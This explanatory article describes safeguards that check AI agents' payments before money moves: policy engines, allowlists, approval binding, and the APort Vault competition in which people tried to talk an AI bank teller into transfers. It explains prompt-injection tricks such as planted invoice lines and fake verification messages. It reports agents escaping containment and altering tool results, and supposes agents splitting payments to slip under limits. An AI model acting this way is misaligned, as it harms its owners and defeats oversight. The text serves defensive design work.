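# Transaction simulation and independent policy checks for AI agents that handle money

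## How an AI agent moves money and where a check can stop it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as a web browser, accounting software or a wallet. If one of those tools can spend money, the agent can pay an invoice or buy an asset without a person approving the payment. Transaction simulation and policy checks are safeguards that run outside the language model, before money moves. Simulation runs a proposed transaction on a copy of the current state of a blockchain (a shared ledger that many computers maintain together) and shows what would change. A policy check compares the transaction with fixed rules, such as a list of permitted recipients or a daily limit, and blocks any transaction that breaks one.

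Most experience with these safeguards comes from blockchains, because agents got spending power there first. Gong (2026) explains in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that regulated finance requires identity checks and account opening for every new party, while a blockchain wallet already accepts instructions from software.

A stranger on X asked an AI agent named Lobstar Wilde for 4 SOL, about $320 in the currency of the Solana blockchain, for an uncle's medical treatment. On 22 February 2026 the agent sent him about 52 million units of a token that other strangers had created in its name. Estimates of their value differ. Nik Pash, the agent's developer, writing as pashpashpash, put the loss at roughly $450,000 in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. A Finder article on the website of the radio station K99.1FM, *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026), gives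 about $250,000 and attributes that figure to the agent. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, the recipient sold everything within about fifteen minutes but got only around $40,000, probably because the market was too thin to absorb the sale.

Pash had given the agent a wallet with $50,000, and the token's creators had added five percent of the token's supply. Then a tool name longer than 200 characters made the model provider reject the conversation, and Pash had to start a new session. The restart preserved the agent's files but lost its record of the wallet's balance. The agent read its old messages, resumed its habit of buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token to give to people who begged, and bought about $300 worth. It checked the balance only after the purchase and assumed it had just bought all 52 million tokens there. Pash found no exploit or manipulation.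 The transfer was valid under the blockchain's rules, and his account mentions no component that compared the transfer's size with the request.

### One payment from request to settlement

In this example, a company's agent holds 50,000 USDC in a wallet on Ethereum, a blockchain that records payments and runs programs. USDC is a stablecoin, a token that its issuer, Circle, promises to redeem for one US dollar. The agent pays invoices from two suppliers, A and B, and swaps USDC for WETH on one exchange. WETH, or wrapped ether, is a token version of ether, Ethereum's own currency. A program issues one WETH for each ether deposited and returns the ether when the WETH is handed back. Exchanges use WETH so that their software can treat ether like any other token.

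Supplier A sends an invoice for 1,200 USDC, and an employee tells the agent to pay it. The model reads the invoice and produces a tool call, a structured request such as "pay supplier A 1,200 USDC". Ordinary software turns the request into a transaction by looking up A's address, converting the amount into the token's units and adding a fee. The wallet software then signs the transaction, using a secret key to compute a signature that proves the key's holder authorised exactly these contents. The signed transaction goes out to the network, where a validator (one of the computers that maintain the ledger) puts it in a block. The network executes the transaction, and A's balance rises by 1,200 USDC. About 15 minutes later, in normal conditions, the network treats the block as final and the payment has settled.

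*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026), a survey of 317 studies, systems and standards, divides the same path into six stages: observe, reason, plan, authorise, execute and verify. An error in one stage carries through to the later ones. If someone has planted an instruction in the invoice, the agent goes wrong while reading it, and the software that builds, signs and broadcasts the transaction then correctly carries out a bad plan.

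The survey also sorts agents by how much authority they have. Some only read the blockchain, and some draft transactions for a person to sign. Under delegated execution, an agent acts alone within limits that the wallet enforces, and in multi-agent workflows several agents must agree. The company's agent follows the pattern that Algithami calls autonomous signing. It can construct a transaction, get it signed and submit it with no person approving each one. Algithami rates this as the riskiest pattern for a single agent because it removes the person who used to make the final check, and recommends that the agent never hold the key but request each signature from a separate service that can refuse.

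### What a transaction contains

Four fields of an Ethereum transaction matter most for a check. The sender is the account that pays, and the network works it out from the signature. The target is the address that receives the transaction. The value is the amount of ether to send. The call data is a string of bytes with instructions for the target, if the target is a program.

Such a program is called a smart contract. It has its own address on the blockchain, and its code runs whenever a transaction calls it. USDC is itself a smart contract, essentially a table of who owns how much, plus functions for changing it. Paying supplier A in USDC therefore means sending a message to the USDC contract, and A's address appears only in the call data.

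| Field | Pay supplier A 1 ether | Pay supplier A 1,200 USDC | Let the exchange take 5,000 USDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | The company's account | The company's account | The company's account |
| Target | Supplier A | The USDC contract | The USDC contract |
| Value | 1 ether | 0 | 0 |
| Call data | Empty | transfer; supplier A; 1,200,000,000 | approve; the exchange's contract; 5,000,000,000 |

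A check has to decode the call data, because the target and the value show only a zero-value message to a reputable contract, whoever is getting the money. The first four bytes of the call data are the function selector, a short code derived from the function's name and the types of its arguments, and the arguments follow. USDC amounts are in millionths, so 1,200 USDC appears as 1,200,000,000, and one extra zero would make the payment ten times too large.

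The last column shows a token approval, which lets another address take up to a stated amount of a token later. To swap, the company's agent must first approve the exchange's contract for 5,000 USDC. It then calls the exchange, which collects the USDC and pays out WETH. The approval itself changes no balance, so a check that only detects outgoing money would pass it. Many applications request unlimited approval so users don't have to repeat this step. If the agent grants it, it exposes all 50,000 USDC, and any USDC that arrives later, to whoever controls the approved address or finds a flaw in its code.

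So far the company's account has been the simplest kind, which executes any transaction carrying a valid signature from its key. Anyone who steals the key, or tricks the agent into using it, can empty the account. A smart-contract wallet instead holds the money in a contract that applies its own spending rules before it pays. A contract cannot start a transaction, so someone has to submit one to it. Under ERC-4337, a widely used standard for such wallets, the agent signs a "UserOperation" containing the wallet's address, the call it wants made, the fee settings and proof of authorisation. An intermediary called a bundler packs several of these into an ordinary transaction and sends it to a shared contract, EntryPoint. EntryPoint runs the wallet's validation code and makes the call only if the operation passes. The payment to supplier A is now a call inside a UserOperation inside the bundler's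 transaction, and a check must decode all three layers to find out who gets paid.

### Why a payment rarely comes back

If a contract hits an error, it can revert, and Ethereum then undoes every change the call made. It doesn't undo a call that succeeds. The network has no operator who can cancel a final transaction, and the sender's key can't move tokens out of the recipient's account. Circle can freeze USDC at an address, which stops the holder from spending it but doesn't by itself return it. Otherwise, the sender has to rely on the recipient to return the tokens, and the man who received Lobstar Wilde's tokens had sold them within 15 minutes.

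Card payments are easier to reverse. A cardholder can dispute a charge weeks after the purchase, and the bank can take the money back from the merchant through a chargeback. US law also caps a credit-card holder's liability for unauthorised charges at $50. It is less certain how well these protections apply to agents, because the cardholder did authorise the agent, even if not the particular purchase. Payment mandates, which are signed records of what a user has allowed an agent to buy, are meant to settle that question. Customers of trading platforms have less protection. The Finder article carried by K99.1FM reviewed the terms of Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull, and found that all of them leave the risk of an agent's investment decisions with the customer. The US scheme that protects brokerage accounts does not help either, since it covers assets that go missing when a broker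 fails, not unwanted trades.

With so little chance of repair afterwards, most of the protection has to come before the transfer.

### Four places for a check

A check at the tool call examines the agent's request in business terms, such as paying supplier A 1,200 USDC for a particular invoice. It can compare the request with the company's purchase records, which may not be available to any later check. It cannot inspect the transaction that the software will build, so if the supplier file holds the wrong address for A, the request still looks correct. The check also covers only the tools it is attached to, so an agent that can reach the signing service another way can bypass it.

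Just before signing, the transaction is fully specified but no money has moved. A check at this point can decode the call data, compare the recipient and amount with the rules, and simulate the result. If the signing service refuses every transaction that has not passed, the check applies no matter which tool the request came from. It cannot guarantee that the blockchain will be in the same state when the transaction executes a few seconds later. This matters little for a fixed payment of 1,200 USDC, but a good deal for a swap, because the price can change in that time.

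Rules inside the wallet contract run during execution, against the actual state of the blockchain. Algithami sees their main benefit as limiting the loss when an attacker has taken over the agent. For example, a limit of 100 USDC a day holds regardless of the agent's state, because the contract enforces it rather than the agent's computer. However, changing the rules can be slow and expensive, and the contract has no access to invoice data unless someone puts it on the blockchain. The contract's code can also have bugs, or rules that permit more than their author realised.

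After settlement, a check can no longer stop the payment, but it can compare the new balances and approvals with what the agent was supposed to do, suspend the agent before it pays again, and trigger compensation. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, built a compensation system in which the company providing an agent locks up money to back specific promises, for example that the agent will pay only merchants on an approved list and never more than a set amount at once. Software records the agent's tool calls. A user who spots a breach files a claim with a small deposit, and an independent verifier runs the promised rule over the record. If the rule was broken, a contract pays out a fixed sum, which may be much smaller than the loss. Across three sets of agent tests, the system caught at least one violation in 63.6% of the runs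 that contained any, with a false alarm rate of 6.7%. When the agents' software recorded permissions and security-relevant actions as structured data instead of leaving them in conversation, the system caught 79.8%, with a false alarm rate of 7.4%. The rules therefore still missed about a fifth of the bad runs, even with the full record and no time pressure.

### Three causes of harm

Lobstar Wilde's transfer was a mistake caused by the agent's false belief about its balance. The company's agent could make a similar mistake, such as misreading a decimal point or paying an invoice twice.

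Prompt injection is text planted in material an agent reads to make it act for someone other than its user. For example, an invoice might include a line in white type saying that supplier A has moved to a new address. A related attack is to manipulate the agent in open conversation. The OECD's *AI Bot Freysa Manipulated to Transfer $47K Prize Pool* (2024) describes a public game in which an agent guarded $47,000 and players tried to talk it into paying out, until one succeeded.

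An agent can also exceed its authority to finish a task, even when nobody has deceived it. If the company's agent is told to pay supplier B by Friday but is short of USDC, it might sell WETH without permission or look for a way to raise its own limit. The better-known cases so far don't involve payments. Hua and colleagues' examples of agents acting in ways nobody intended include the OpenAI agents that escaped containment and attacked the Hugging Face platform. Hua and colleagues also cite METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, which investigated that breach and found agents altering the results of their tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts it reviewed. An agent's own explanation of a payment is therefore weak evidence, and a check is more reliable if it reads the transaction.

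A fixed check uses only the transaction, the rules and perhaps the wallet's recent history, not the agent's reasons. At Pash's valuation, $320 bought about 37,000 tokens, so a cap of 100,000 tokens per transfer would have allowed the intended gift and blocked the transfer of 52 million. It would also have blocked that transfer if the stranger had hidden an instruction in his message, or if the agent had decided it was supposed to be generous. This is a large practical advantage, because comparing two numbers is easy, while working out why a model did something is hard and often takes days.

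Some of these causes are more likely than others to get around the rules. Whether a mistaken payment exceeds a limit is a matter of chance. But someone writing an injected instruction can learn the limit and ask for slightly less, and an agent trying to finish its task despite the limit may split one large payment into several small ones.

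## Rules that allow or refuse each payment

A guard is any component between an agent and its signing key that can refuse a transaction. Most guards contain a policy engine, which applies fixed rules to each request and returns "allow", "deny" or "ask a person". The result depends only on the request, the rules and the spending history, so text hidden in an invoice can affect it only by changing the request.

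### From a request to an answer

When the company's agent wants to pay supplier A, the engine receives a structured request with separate fields for the agent's identity, the action (a transfer), the token (USDC on Ethereum), the amount, the recipient's address and the time. The engine can therefore test each field separately. Most rules either compare two numbers, such as the amount and a limit, or check whether a value is in a list, such as the recipient's address in a list of suppliers.

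*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes one such design, the Open Agent Passport. Each agent has a passport, a signed file that lists the kinds of action the agent may take and the limits on them, for example $5,000 per payment and $25,000 a day. The software that runs the agent pauses before every tool call and sends the request to the engine. The engine refuses at once if the passport is suspended or does not list that kind of action, or if the action has no rules. Otherwise, it checks the rules one by one, typically three to eight, and refuses at the first one the request breaks, giving a reason such as "limit exceeded". A request that breaks none of them goes ahead.

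These rules can contain only comparisons and list lookups, with no loops, so every evaluation finishes. On the developer's servers, the median decision took 53 milliseconds over 1,000 requests, excluding the network round trip. This simplicity also limits which rules a company can write. For example, Uchibeke says the current language cannot on its own express a rule that allows a payment only if a manager has approved it, the receiving account is in the same jurisdiction and the amount is below the 30-day average.

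Like other checks at the tool call, this one fails if an attacker controls the software running the agent. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) proposes a similar engine that runs on a separate computer. It lists this weakness as a limit that such systems share, along with harm from a combination of permitted actions.

### Refusing by default

Nobody can list every bad payment in advance, so policy engines for money usually refuse anything that no rule permits. If the company's agent starts to use a new exchange, its transactions there fail until someone adds a rule. The Open Agent Passport also refuses when a request is incomplete or the engine cannot be reached, so an outage at the engine stops legitimate payments too. In a public competition in March 2026, where people tried to talk an agent into making payments, 173 of the engine's 2,419 refusals were for requests with missing fields or the wrong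 kind of data.

Some designs can allow actions that their rules do not list. *Parallax* (2026) describes a security system that has lists of actions to deny, verify and allow, and passes anything unlisted to a second layer that looks for suspicious patterns. This lets an agent handle tasks its owner did not foresee, but the safety of unforeseen actions depends on how good the pattern detector is. That trade-off is reasonable for an agent that reads files, but harder to justify for one that makes irreversible payments.

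The third answer, asking a person, is for payments that are unusual but may be right. An example policy in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) denies actions by default and sets, for each type of action, a value above which the agent may not act alone. It also distinguishes the user's instructions from those in material the agent retrieved, such as an invoice. This helps against prompt injection, but only if the agent's software labels the source correctly. Support for human approval is often incomplete. The Open Agent Passport specifies it, but as of March 2026 the developer's own implementation did not include it, and companies that wanted it had to build it themselves.

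### Eight checks on a payment to supplier A

*AESP* (Wang, 2026) proposes a policy engine that runs eight checks in a fixed order. The engine is part of the Agent Economic Sovereignty Protocol, which is meant to let agents pay on their own within limits their owner sets. The table shows how a policy the company might write would apply to the 1,200 USDC payment.

| Check | The company's rule | The payment | Result |
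|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Amount | At most 2,000 USDC per payment | 1,200 USDC | Pass |
| 2. Time | Between 09:00 and 21:00 | 14:10 | Pass |
| 3. Recipient | Supplier A or supplier B | Supplier A | Pass |
| 4. Blockchain | Ethereum | Ethereum | Pass |
| 5. Method | Transfer | Transfer | Pass |
| 6. First payment | A person reviews the first payment under this policy | The agent paid A last month | Pass |
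| 7. Remaining balance | At least 10,000 USDC | 48,800 USDC | Pass |
| 8. Budget | At most 5,000 USDC a day | 1,900 spent today, 3,100 with this payment | Pass |

All eight checks pass, so the engine approves the payment and sets aside 1,200 USDC of the day's budget. The payment would have failed the third check if an injected instruction had replaced A's address with a thief's, or the first check if the agent had added a zero to the amount.

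When a payment fails one policy, AESP tries the agent's other policies and, if none permits the payment, sends it to the owner's phone. The owner can approve, reject or change it, and by default the request expires after 30 minutes. This lets the owner approve legitimate payments that the rules did not anticipate. But the payment to the thief's address may also reach an employee who has read the same invoice, believes that supplier A has moved, and approves it.

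The sixth check tests whether the agent has made any payment under the policy, not whether it has paid this recipient. If A and B share a policy and the company later adds supplier C, the owner must confirm the addition, but the agent's first payment to C needs no review. The company could avoid this by writing a separate policy for each supplier. The third, fourth and fifth checks apply only when their lists contain something. If the company removes both suppliers, the empty list permits payments to every address, although most people would expect it to permit none. AESP therefore requires a fingerprint or face scan before it accepts a change that clears the list of recipients. In the Open Agent Passport, an empty list of permitted actions blocks every action.

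Wang has published the code and a plan for testing it, but no results. Wang aims to block at least 90% of unauthorised requests automatically while stopping or escalating at most 5% of legitimate ones. As described, though, the full system sends every failed request to a person, so it would block none of them automatically. The 90% target makes sense only for a version that drops failed requests, which Wang plans to test for comparison. The planned test is also fairly easy. About 950 of its 1,000 unauthorised requests break at least one of the eight conditions the engine checks, so an engine without bugs should catch all of those.

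### When several policies apply

AESP allows a payment if it passes all eight checks in at least one policy. Suppose the company's treasurer added an emergency policy that lets the agent pay up to 10,000 USDC to any address, and forgot to remove it. A payment of 8,000 USDC to a stranger fails the supplier policy on both amount and recipient, but still goes through because the emergency policy permits it. Adding a policy can only widen what the agent may do, so the loosest policy sets the real limit. Wang chose this design so that each policy can grant one specific permission, and makes the owner responsible for not granting too much.

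Cedar, a policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), has "permit" rules, which grant access and add up much as permissions do in AESP, and "forbid" rules, which override every permit rule. The engine allows a request only if at least one permit rule matches it and no forbid rule does, according to Cedar's documentation. A single rule forbidding payments outside the supplier list would have stopped the 8,000 USDC payment, whatever the emergency policy allowed. AWS has used automated reasoning, software that checks a property mathematically for all cases, to prove that the order of the rules makes no difference. Amazon's service for running agents, Bedrock AgentCore, applies Cedar rules to their tool calls, according to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*.

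Cedar can allow a payment that a rule was meant to block if that rule fails to run. Suppose a forbid rule blocks payments to certain countries, but a request arrives with no country field. The rule produces an error, so Cedar skips the rule and allows the payment if a permit rule matches. Cedar's designers considered denying every request that causes an error, but feared that one faulty rule could break an application that had worked well with a hundred others. Cedar reports the error along with its decision, so an application can still refuse the payment, which is safer when payments are irreversible.

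| Situation | AESP | Cedar | Open Agent Passport |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rule grants permission and another prohibits the payment | No overriding prohibitions; one permissive policy is enough | Deny | Deny |
| No rule covers the payment | Ask a person | Deny | Deny |
| Missing or malformed data prevents evaluation | Ask a person if the transaction cannot be decoded | Skip the affected rule | Deny |

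### Mistakes with units

The USDC contract counts in base units, the smallest amounts it can handle, each equal to one millionth of a USDC. Many other tokens, including WETH, have 18 decimal places instead of six, so 1,000 WETH is 10²¹ base units, while 1,000 USDC is 10⁹.

If the company enters its limit as 2,000 but the engine receives amounts in base units, the engine refuses any payment above 0.002 USDC, and someone will notice quickly. The opposite mistake is much more dangerous. If the limit is stored as 2,000,000,000 base units but requests give amounts in whole USDC, the engine allows payments of up to two billion USDC. Ordinary invoices still go through, so nothing looks wrong until a very large payment also succeeds. Sharing a limit between tokens causes a similar problem. If a limit of one WETH is stored only as a number of base units, applying it to USDC allows a payment of one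 trillion USDC.

AESP ties each limit to a particular token contract on a particular blockchain and expresses it in that token's base units. Checking that the amount is a number would not be enough, since 1,200 and 1,200,000,000 are both numbers. AESP reads the token from the transaction itself, and a payment does not pass if the policy has no limit for its token. AESP does not convert between tokens, so a company with limits for USDC and WETH still has no combined limit in dollars.

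### Signing exactly what was checked

A policy engine can correctly approve one payment while the wallet signs a different one. Suppose the agent's software sends the engine a description, "1,200 USDC to supplier A", and separately sends the wallet a transaction to sign. An attacker who controls that software can describe an acceptable payment to the engine and send the wallet a different transaction. A bug can cause the same mismatch if the software rebuilds the transaction after the check and gets a field wrong.

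AESP uses one isolated process to decode each transaction, apply the rules to the decoded contents and sign that same transaction. The process does not rely on the amount or recipient that the agent claims. It also does not sign a bare hash (a short fingerprint computed from data), because nobody can recover a recipient or an amount from one. This protects the company only if the agent has no other way to use the key.

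Human approval makes the problem harder, because minutes can pass between the decision and the payment. European rules on remote payments already deal with this: the customer must see the amount and the payee, and the approval code becomes invalid if either changes. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, apply the same idea to agents. Their system runs on a separate computer and works as follows:

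1. It rewrites the agent's tool call in a standard form and computes a hash of it, which changes if any detail of the call changes.
2. It writes the approval message from that form, keeping the agent's own explanation in a box marked as untrusted.
3. The user's phone signs a message tied to the hash.
4. The system carries out its own stored copy of the call, once.

In 27,108 scripted trials and 609 attack pairs from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, tying each approval to a specific action stopped attackers from swapping in a different action after approval or using an approval twice. Approvals that were not tied to a specific action failed to stop these attacks every time. Kodathala and colleagues also examined ten existing software packages for running agents. They could test eight for this protection, and in four of those the action could change after someone had approved it.

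The source of the approval message also matters. When Kodathala and colleagues used 15 language models as approvers, the models caught 30% of attacks if the agent described its own action and 98% if the message came from the stored call. They also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. The study included no human approvers, so these figures are weak evidence of how carefully an employee would read the message.

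A system can also compare only the most important details. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) describes such a check for agents that use web browsers. The check records the approved recipient and amount and compares them with the request the browser finally sends. If either has changed, it stops the payment and asks for approval again. This suits an online purchase, but in the company's swap of USDC for WETH it would miss a change in the minimum amount of WETH the company is willing to accept, and the company could lose most of the trade's value. Tying the decision to the whole transaction avoids this but is less convenient, because if a transaction gets stuck and the wallet raises the fee, the result is a new transaction that needs a new decision.

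### The APort Vault experiment

APort Technologies, the developer of the Open Agent Passport, ran the largest test of a payment policy engine so far. In March 2026 it opened a public competition, with prizes of up to $5,000, in which people chatted with an AI bank teller and tried to get it to transfer money. In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) then replayed 4,371 of these human-written attacks against 14 models from eight companies, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. The bank was simulated and no real money moved.

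Each attack ran with and without the policy engine, which checked each requested transfer against the rules before the bank could carry it out. Without the engine, the bank carried out any valid transfer that the model requested. Each attack also ran in two forms, one with only the attacker's last message and one with all the attacker's messages in order. The experiment produced 225,964 runs, although not every combination was completed. The five levels of the competition had different rules.

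| Level | What the rules permit | Runs with the engine that included a payment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any recipient, up to $50,000 | 1,904 |
| 2 | Three listed recipients, up to $2,500 | 553 |
| 3 | One listed recipient, up to $500 | 3 |
| 4 | One listed recipient, up to $1,000, with an audit code | 24,814 |
| 5 | No payments | 0 |

Levels 2 to 4 matter most, because their rules permit some payments and forbid others. Money went to a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 runs with the model alone, and in none of 69,297 runs with the engine. In 68,970 cases, the same attack ran on the same model in the same form both with and without the engine. These cases produced 105 forbidden payments without the engine and none with it. The models asked to make payments about equally often in both conditions, so the engine did not prevent forbidden payments by making the models more cautious.

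Forbidden payments were rare even without the engine, at about 0.2% of runs, and five of the 14 models made none. The attacks at these levels came from 790 sessions, each one participant's attempt. Only 24 sessions produced a forbidden payment on any model, and one of them accounted for 67 of the 140 forbidden payments. Most of the successful attacks at Level 2 used the same trick, a message made to look as if the bank's own software had already verified the recipient. It worked on seven of the models but had no effect on the engine, which compared the recipient with the list and did not read the conversation.

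### How much the zero proves

The engine could still fail, even though no failures were observed. The 69,297 runs were not independent tests, because each attacker's messages were used many times against different models, so Uchibeke bases the main estimate of uncertainty on the 790 sessions. If a fraction *p* of sessions could defeat the engine, the chance of seeing no failures in 790 sessions would be (1 − *p*)^790. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/790, or 0.38%. So, with 95% confidence, fewer than about one session in 260 would defeat the engine.

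That bound applies only to attackers like those in the competition. It is also weak evidence about rare bugs. A policy engine gives the same answer to the same request every time, so thousands of ordinary requests will not reveal a flaw that only an unusual request triggers.

Uchibeke, who designed, ran and analysed the experiment, also founded the company that develops the engine. Uchibeke discloses this conflict of interest and has released the individual runs and the scoring code, so others can check most of the counts.

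The choice of outcome is a more serious problem. The experiment counts payments to recipients who are not on the list, which are the payments the engine is designed to refuse. If the engine works correctly, the count must be zero, however persuasive the attacker is. The result therefore shows that the engine checked every payment and applied its rule correctly, but it does not show how much harm the rule prevents. Uchibeke partly accepts this point, and describes the zero as a property of a correctly configured engine with a clear list.

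A payment still went through in 25,370 runs at Levels 2 to 4, which shows that the engine was not simply blocking everything. But every one of those runs began with a message from someone trying to get money out of the bank, and the experiment did not judge whether any particular payment was legitimate. Almost all of them were at Level 4, where the model was instructed to make properly documented payments to one listed address. In the live competition, participants succeeded in 87.2% of attempts at that level with payments that satisfied every rule, according to Uchibeke's *1,149 Humans Tried to Social-Engineer Our AI Banker*.

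An earlier headline result has a similar weakness. In *Before the Tool Call*, Uchibeke reported that attackers succeeded in 74.6% of attempts under permissive rules (Level 1, which allowed any recipient) and in none of 879 under restrictive ones (Level 5, which allowed no payments). In *What We Learned from 4,437 AI Guardrail Decisions*, Uchibeke calls Level 5 "unwinnable by design". Some participants complained about this on the competition's page on CTFtime, a site that lists security contests. One of them had tried altering the format of requests and the network messages, but the engine's decision did not change. This is a small piece of evidence about attacks on the engine rather than the model. The later replay did not test such attacks.

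The simulated bank was also simpler than a blockchain wallet. Its transfer request had a plain field for the recipient, while in an Ethereum payment the recipient can be nested inside several layers of call data. Every message came from an attacker, so the experiment could not measure how often the engine would refuse an ordinary customer's payment. The engine refused 187 of the 25,640 transfers it examined at Levels 2 to 4, 148 of them because the recipient was not on the list.

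## Allowlists of contracts, functions and recipients

An allowlist is a list of permitted contracts, functions or recipients that excludes everything else. Before a guard can check an Ethereum transaction against an allowlist of recipients, it must work out from the call data who could end up with the money.

### Reading the call data

One example is the approval that lets the exchange collect 5,000 USDC from the company's wallet. The USDC contract follows ERC-20, the usual standard for Ethereum tokens, which defines an "approve" function whose arguments are the spender's address and the amount. A guard reads the target first, then the selector, then the arguments.

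| Part of the transaction | Contents | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Address of the USDC contract | The contract that will run |
| Call data, bytes 1–4 | 0x095ea7b3 | The "approve" function |
| Call data, bytes 5–36 | 12 zero bytes, then the exchange's 20-byte address | The spender |
| Call data, bytes 37–68 | Zeros, then 12a05f200 | 5,000,000,000 base units, or 5,000 USDC |

The selector is the beginning of a hash of the text "approve(address,uint256)", so it is the same for every ERC-20 token. Each argument fills 32 bytes. The amount is in hexadecimal, so an unlimited approval, which normally uses the largest number that fits (2²⁵⁶ − 1), appears as 64 f's in a row.

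A guard needs the contract's ABI, a file that lists its functions and the types of their arguments, to tell which argument is which. Turnkey, a company that holds keys and signs transactions for other companies' software, explains in *Smart contract interfaces* that customers upload an ABI for each contract address and can then write rules about named arguments. Without an ABI, a rule has to select bytes by position and can silently stop working if the encoding changes.

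An ABI describes a contract but does not prove what its code does. Anyone can publish a contract with a function called "transfer" that does something else entirely. A selector is therefore meaningful only when paired with a contract the company already trusts.

### Three versions of one rule

The company wants its agent to pay suppliers A and B and to swap USDC for WETH on one exchange. It could write the rule at three levels of detail.

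| What the rule fixes | What it permits | Harm that still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Any call to the USDC contract or the exchange | Sending all 50,000 USDC to a thief |
| Contract and function | "Transfer" and "approve" on USDC, "swap" on the exchange | Sending all 50,000 USDC to a thief, or sending him the WETH from a swap |
| Contract, function and arguments | Transfers to A or B; approval of the exchange for up to 5,000 USDC; swaps from USDC to WETH that pay the company's wallet | Repeated payments to A, a swap at a terrible price, or a loss through a flaw in the exchange |

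Even an allowlist of only two contracts lets an agent send USDC to anyone if one of them is the USDC contract, because every USDC payment goes through it. Restricting the list to named functions blocks operations the company never uses, such as borrowing against its tokens, but does little to protect the balance.

The "approve" function doesn't move money itself, but it lets another address take money later. A rule that permits "approve" therefore has to specify which spender the agent may approve. Suppose the company uses a wallet only for swaps, so its rule permits "approve" and "swap" but not "transfer". If an injected instruction makes the agent approve a thief's address for 50,000 USDC, the approval passes. The thief then collects the money with a transaction from his own account, which the company's guard doesn't check.

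Owners of large wallets write rules this detailed. *Self Audit*, a review of the permissions for the endowment of the Ethereum Name Service (ENS), pairs tokens such as the stablecoins DAI and USDT with a specific contract that may spend them. Fireblocks, another signing service, treats approvals as a separate type of rule from transfers and contract calls, according to its *TAP API Developer Guide*. Swaps need equally careful rules, such as an example in Gnosis Guild's *Conditions* that permits swaps on the exchange Balancer only between WETH and DAI, and only if the wallet is both sender and recipient.

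An agent can also grant access to tokens without sending a transaction. Many tokens accept a "permit", a signed message that someone else can submit later to the same effect as an approval. A guard that checks only transactions misses these messages. Turnkey can apply rules to them, but the sample rules in *Ethereum (EVM)* need more work before they are safe for an agent. Several cover Permit2, a contract that can move multiple tokens with one signed message, and none of these requires a specific spender. The sample for permissions below 100 USDC allows a message if any permission in it qualifies, so a message with one permission for 50 USDC and another for 50,000 USDC would pass. Requiring every permission to qualify would prevent this.

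### Calls inside other calls

A wallet can bundle an approval and a swap into a single transaction. The outer function is then one such as "executeBatch", and the approval and swap are in its arguments. A rule that permits "executeBatch" without restricting the inner calls permits any inner call. Turnkey's sample rule for batches requires every inner call to go to one listed contract and to send no ether. It does not check the inner call data, so it amounts to a contract-only rule. If the listed contract is USDC, a batch could still approve a thief to spend the wallet's USDC.

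Zodiac Roles, Gnosis Guild's permission module for smart-contract wallets, can split a batch of calls and check each one against the full rules. The owner has to enable this for each batching contract (Gnosis Guild, *Transaction Unwrapping*).

Calls to a router, a contract that finds a good price by sending a trade through several exchanges, are harder to check because the call data may contain a list of commands in the router's own format. The guard needs a decoder for that format, and even then the router's code may make further calls that do not appear in the call data. Similarly, Turnkey lists the transfers at the top level of a Solana transaction but not those that another program makes during execution. A rule that every listed transfer must go to supplier A could therefore allow a transaction that also pays someone else, unless the policy restricts which programs the transaction may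 use.

A delegated call is more dangerous than a normal call, in which another contract runs its own code on its own data. In a delegated call, the wallet runs the other contract's code as if it were its own, with access to the wallet's money and stored settings, so that code can replace the wallet's owners or rules. Some wallets need delegated calls for batches and upgrades, so the usual solution is a separate, very short list of contracts whose code the wallet may run this way.

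Ordinary accounts now face a similar risk. Under the EIP-7702 standard, an account's key can sign an authorisation that makes the account run code from a chosen contract. Anyone who gets the authorisation can submit it, and if the code does not check who is calling, anyone can take the account's money. Turnkey recommends an allowlist of contracts for these authorisations, because an attacker can evade a list of bad contracts by publishing a new one. It also warns that if a key may sign arbitrary data, no policy can stop it from signing such an authorisation, because the policy engine cannot recognise every form of it. An agent that needs to sign arbitrary data should use a separate key for that.

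### What a rule would have refused at Bybit

Thieves took about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, on or about 21 February 2025. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea. People, not an AI agent, signed the transaction, but the case is a useful test of rules on delegated calls.

Bybit kept the money in a Safe, a smart-contract wallet that requires signatures from several owners. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reports that at least three people approved what looked like a routine transfer. The attackers had altered Safe's web interface so that it displayed one transaction and sent another to be signed. An interim report by the investigators Sygnia, covered in The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025), traced the alteration to a Safe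 developer's computer. The owners actually signed a delegated call that replaced the wallet's code with the attackers' own.

Using the details that Rivas and colleagues give, it is possible to work out how different rules would have treated that transaction.

| Rule | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The function must be "transfer" | Pass | The attackers' function had the same name and selector |
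| Cap on the amount | Pass | The ether and token amounts were both zero |
| The target must be a listed contract | Refuse | The target was the attackers' contract |
| No delegated calls | Refuse | The transaction was a delegated call |
| Delegated calls only to listed contracts | Refuse | The attackers' contract would not have been on the list |

A complete ban on delegated calls is the simplest of these rules, and it would have allowed Bybit's usual transfers of ether. But it would also have blocked a legitimate delegated call that Bybit made on 14 January to move a different token. A list of approved contracts for delegated calls could have allowed that call and blocked the malicious one.

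The location of the check matters as much as the rule. A check inside the altered web page would have been worthless, and a separate service would have approved the theft if it had read the transaction the page displayed. The attackers also submitted the signed transaction themselves, so Bybit could not rely on a final check before broadcast. Rivas and colleagues suggest that an internal service applying fixed policies might have prevented the theft. To do so, it would have needed to read the exact data the owners were signing and to control at least one signature the wallet required.

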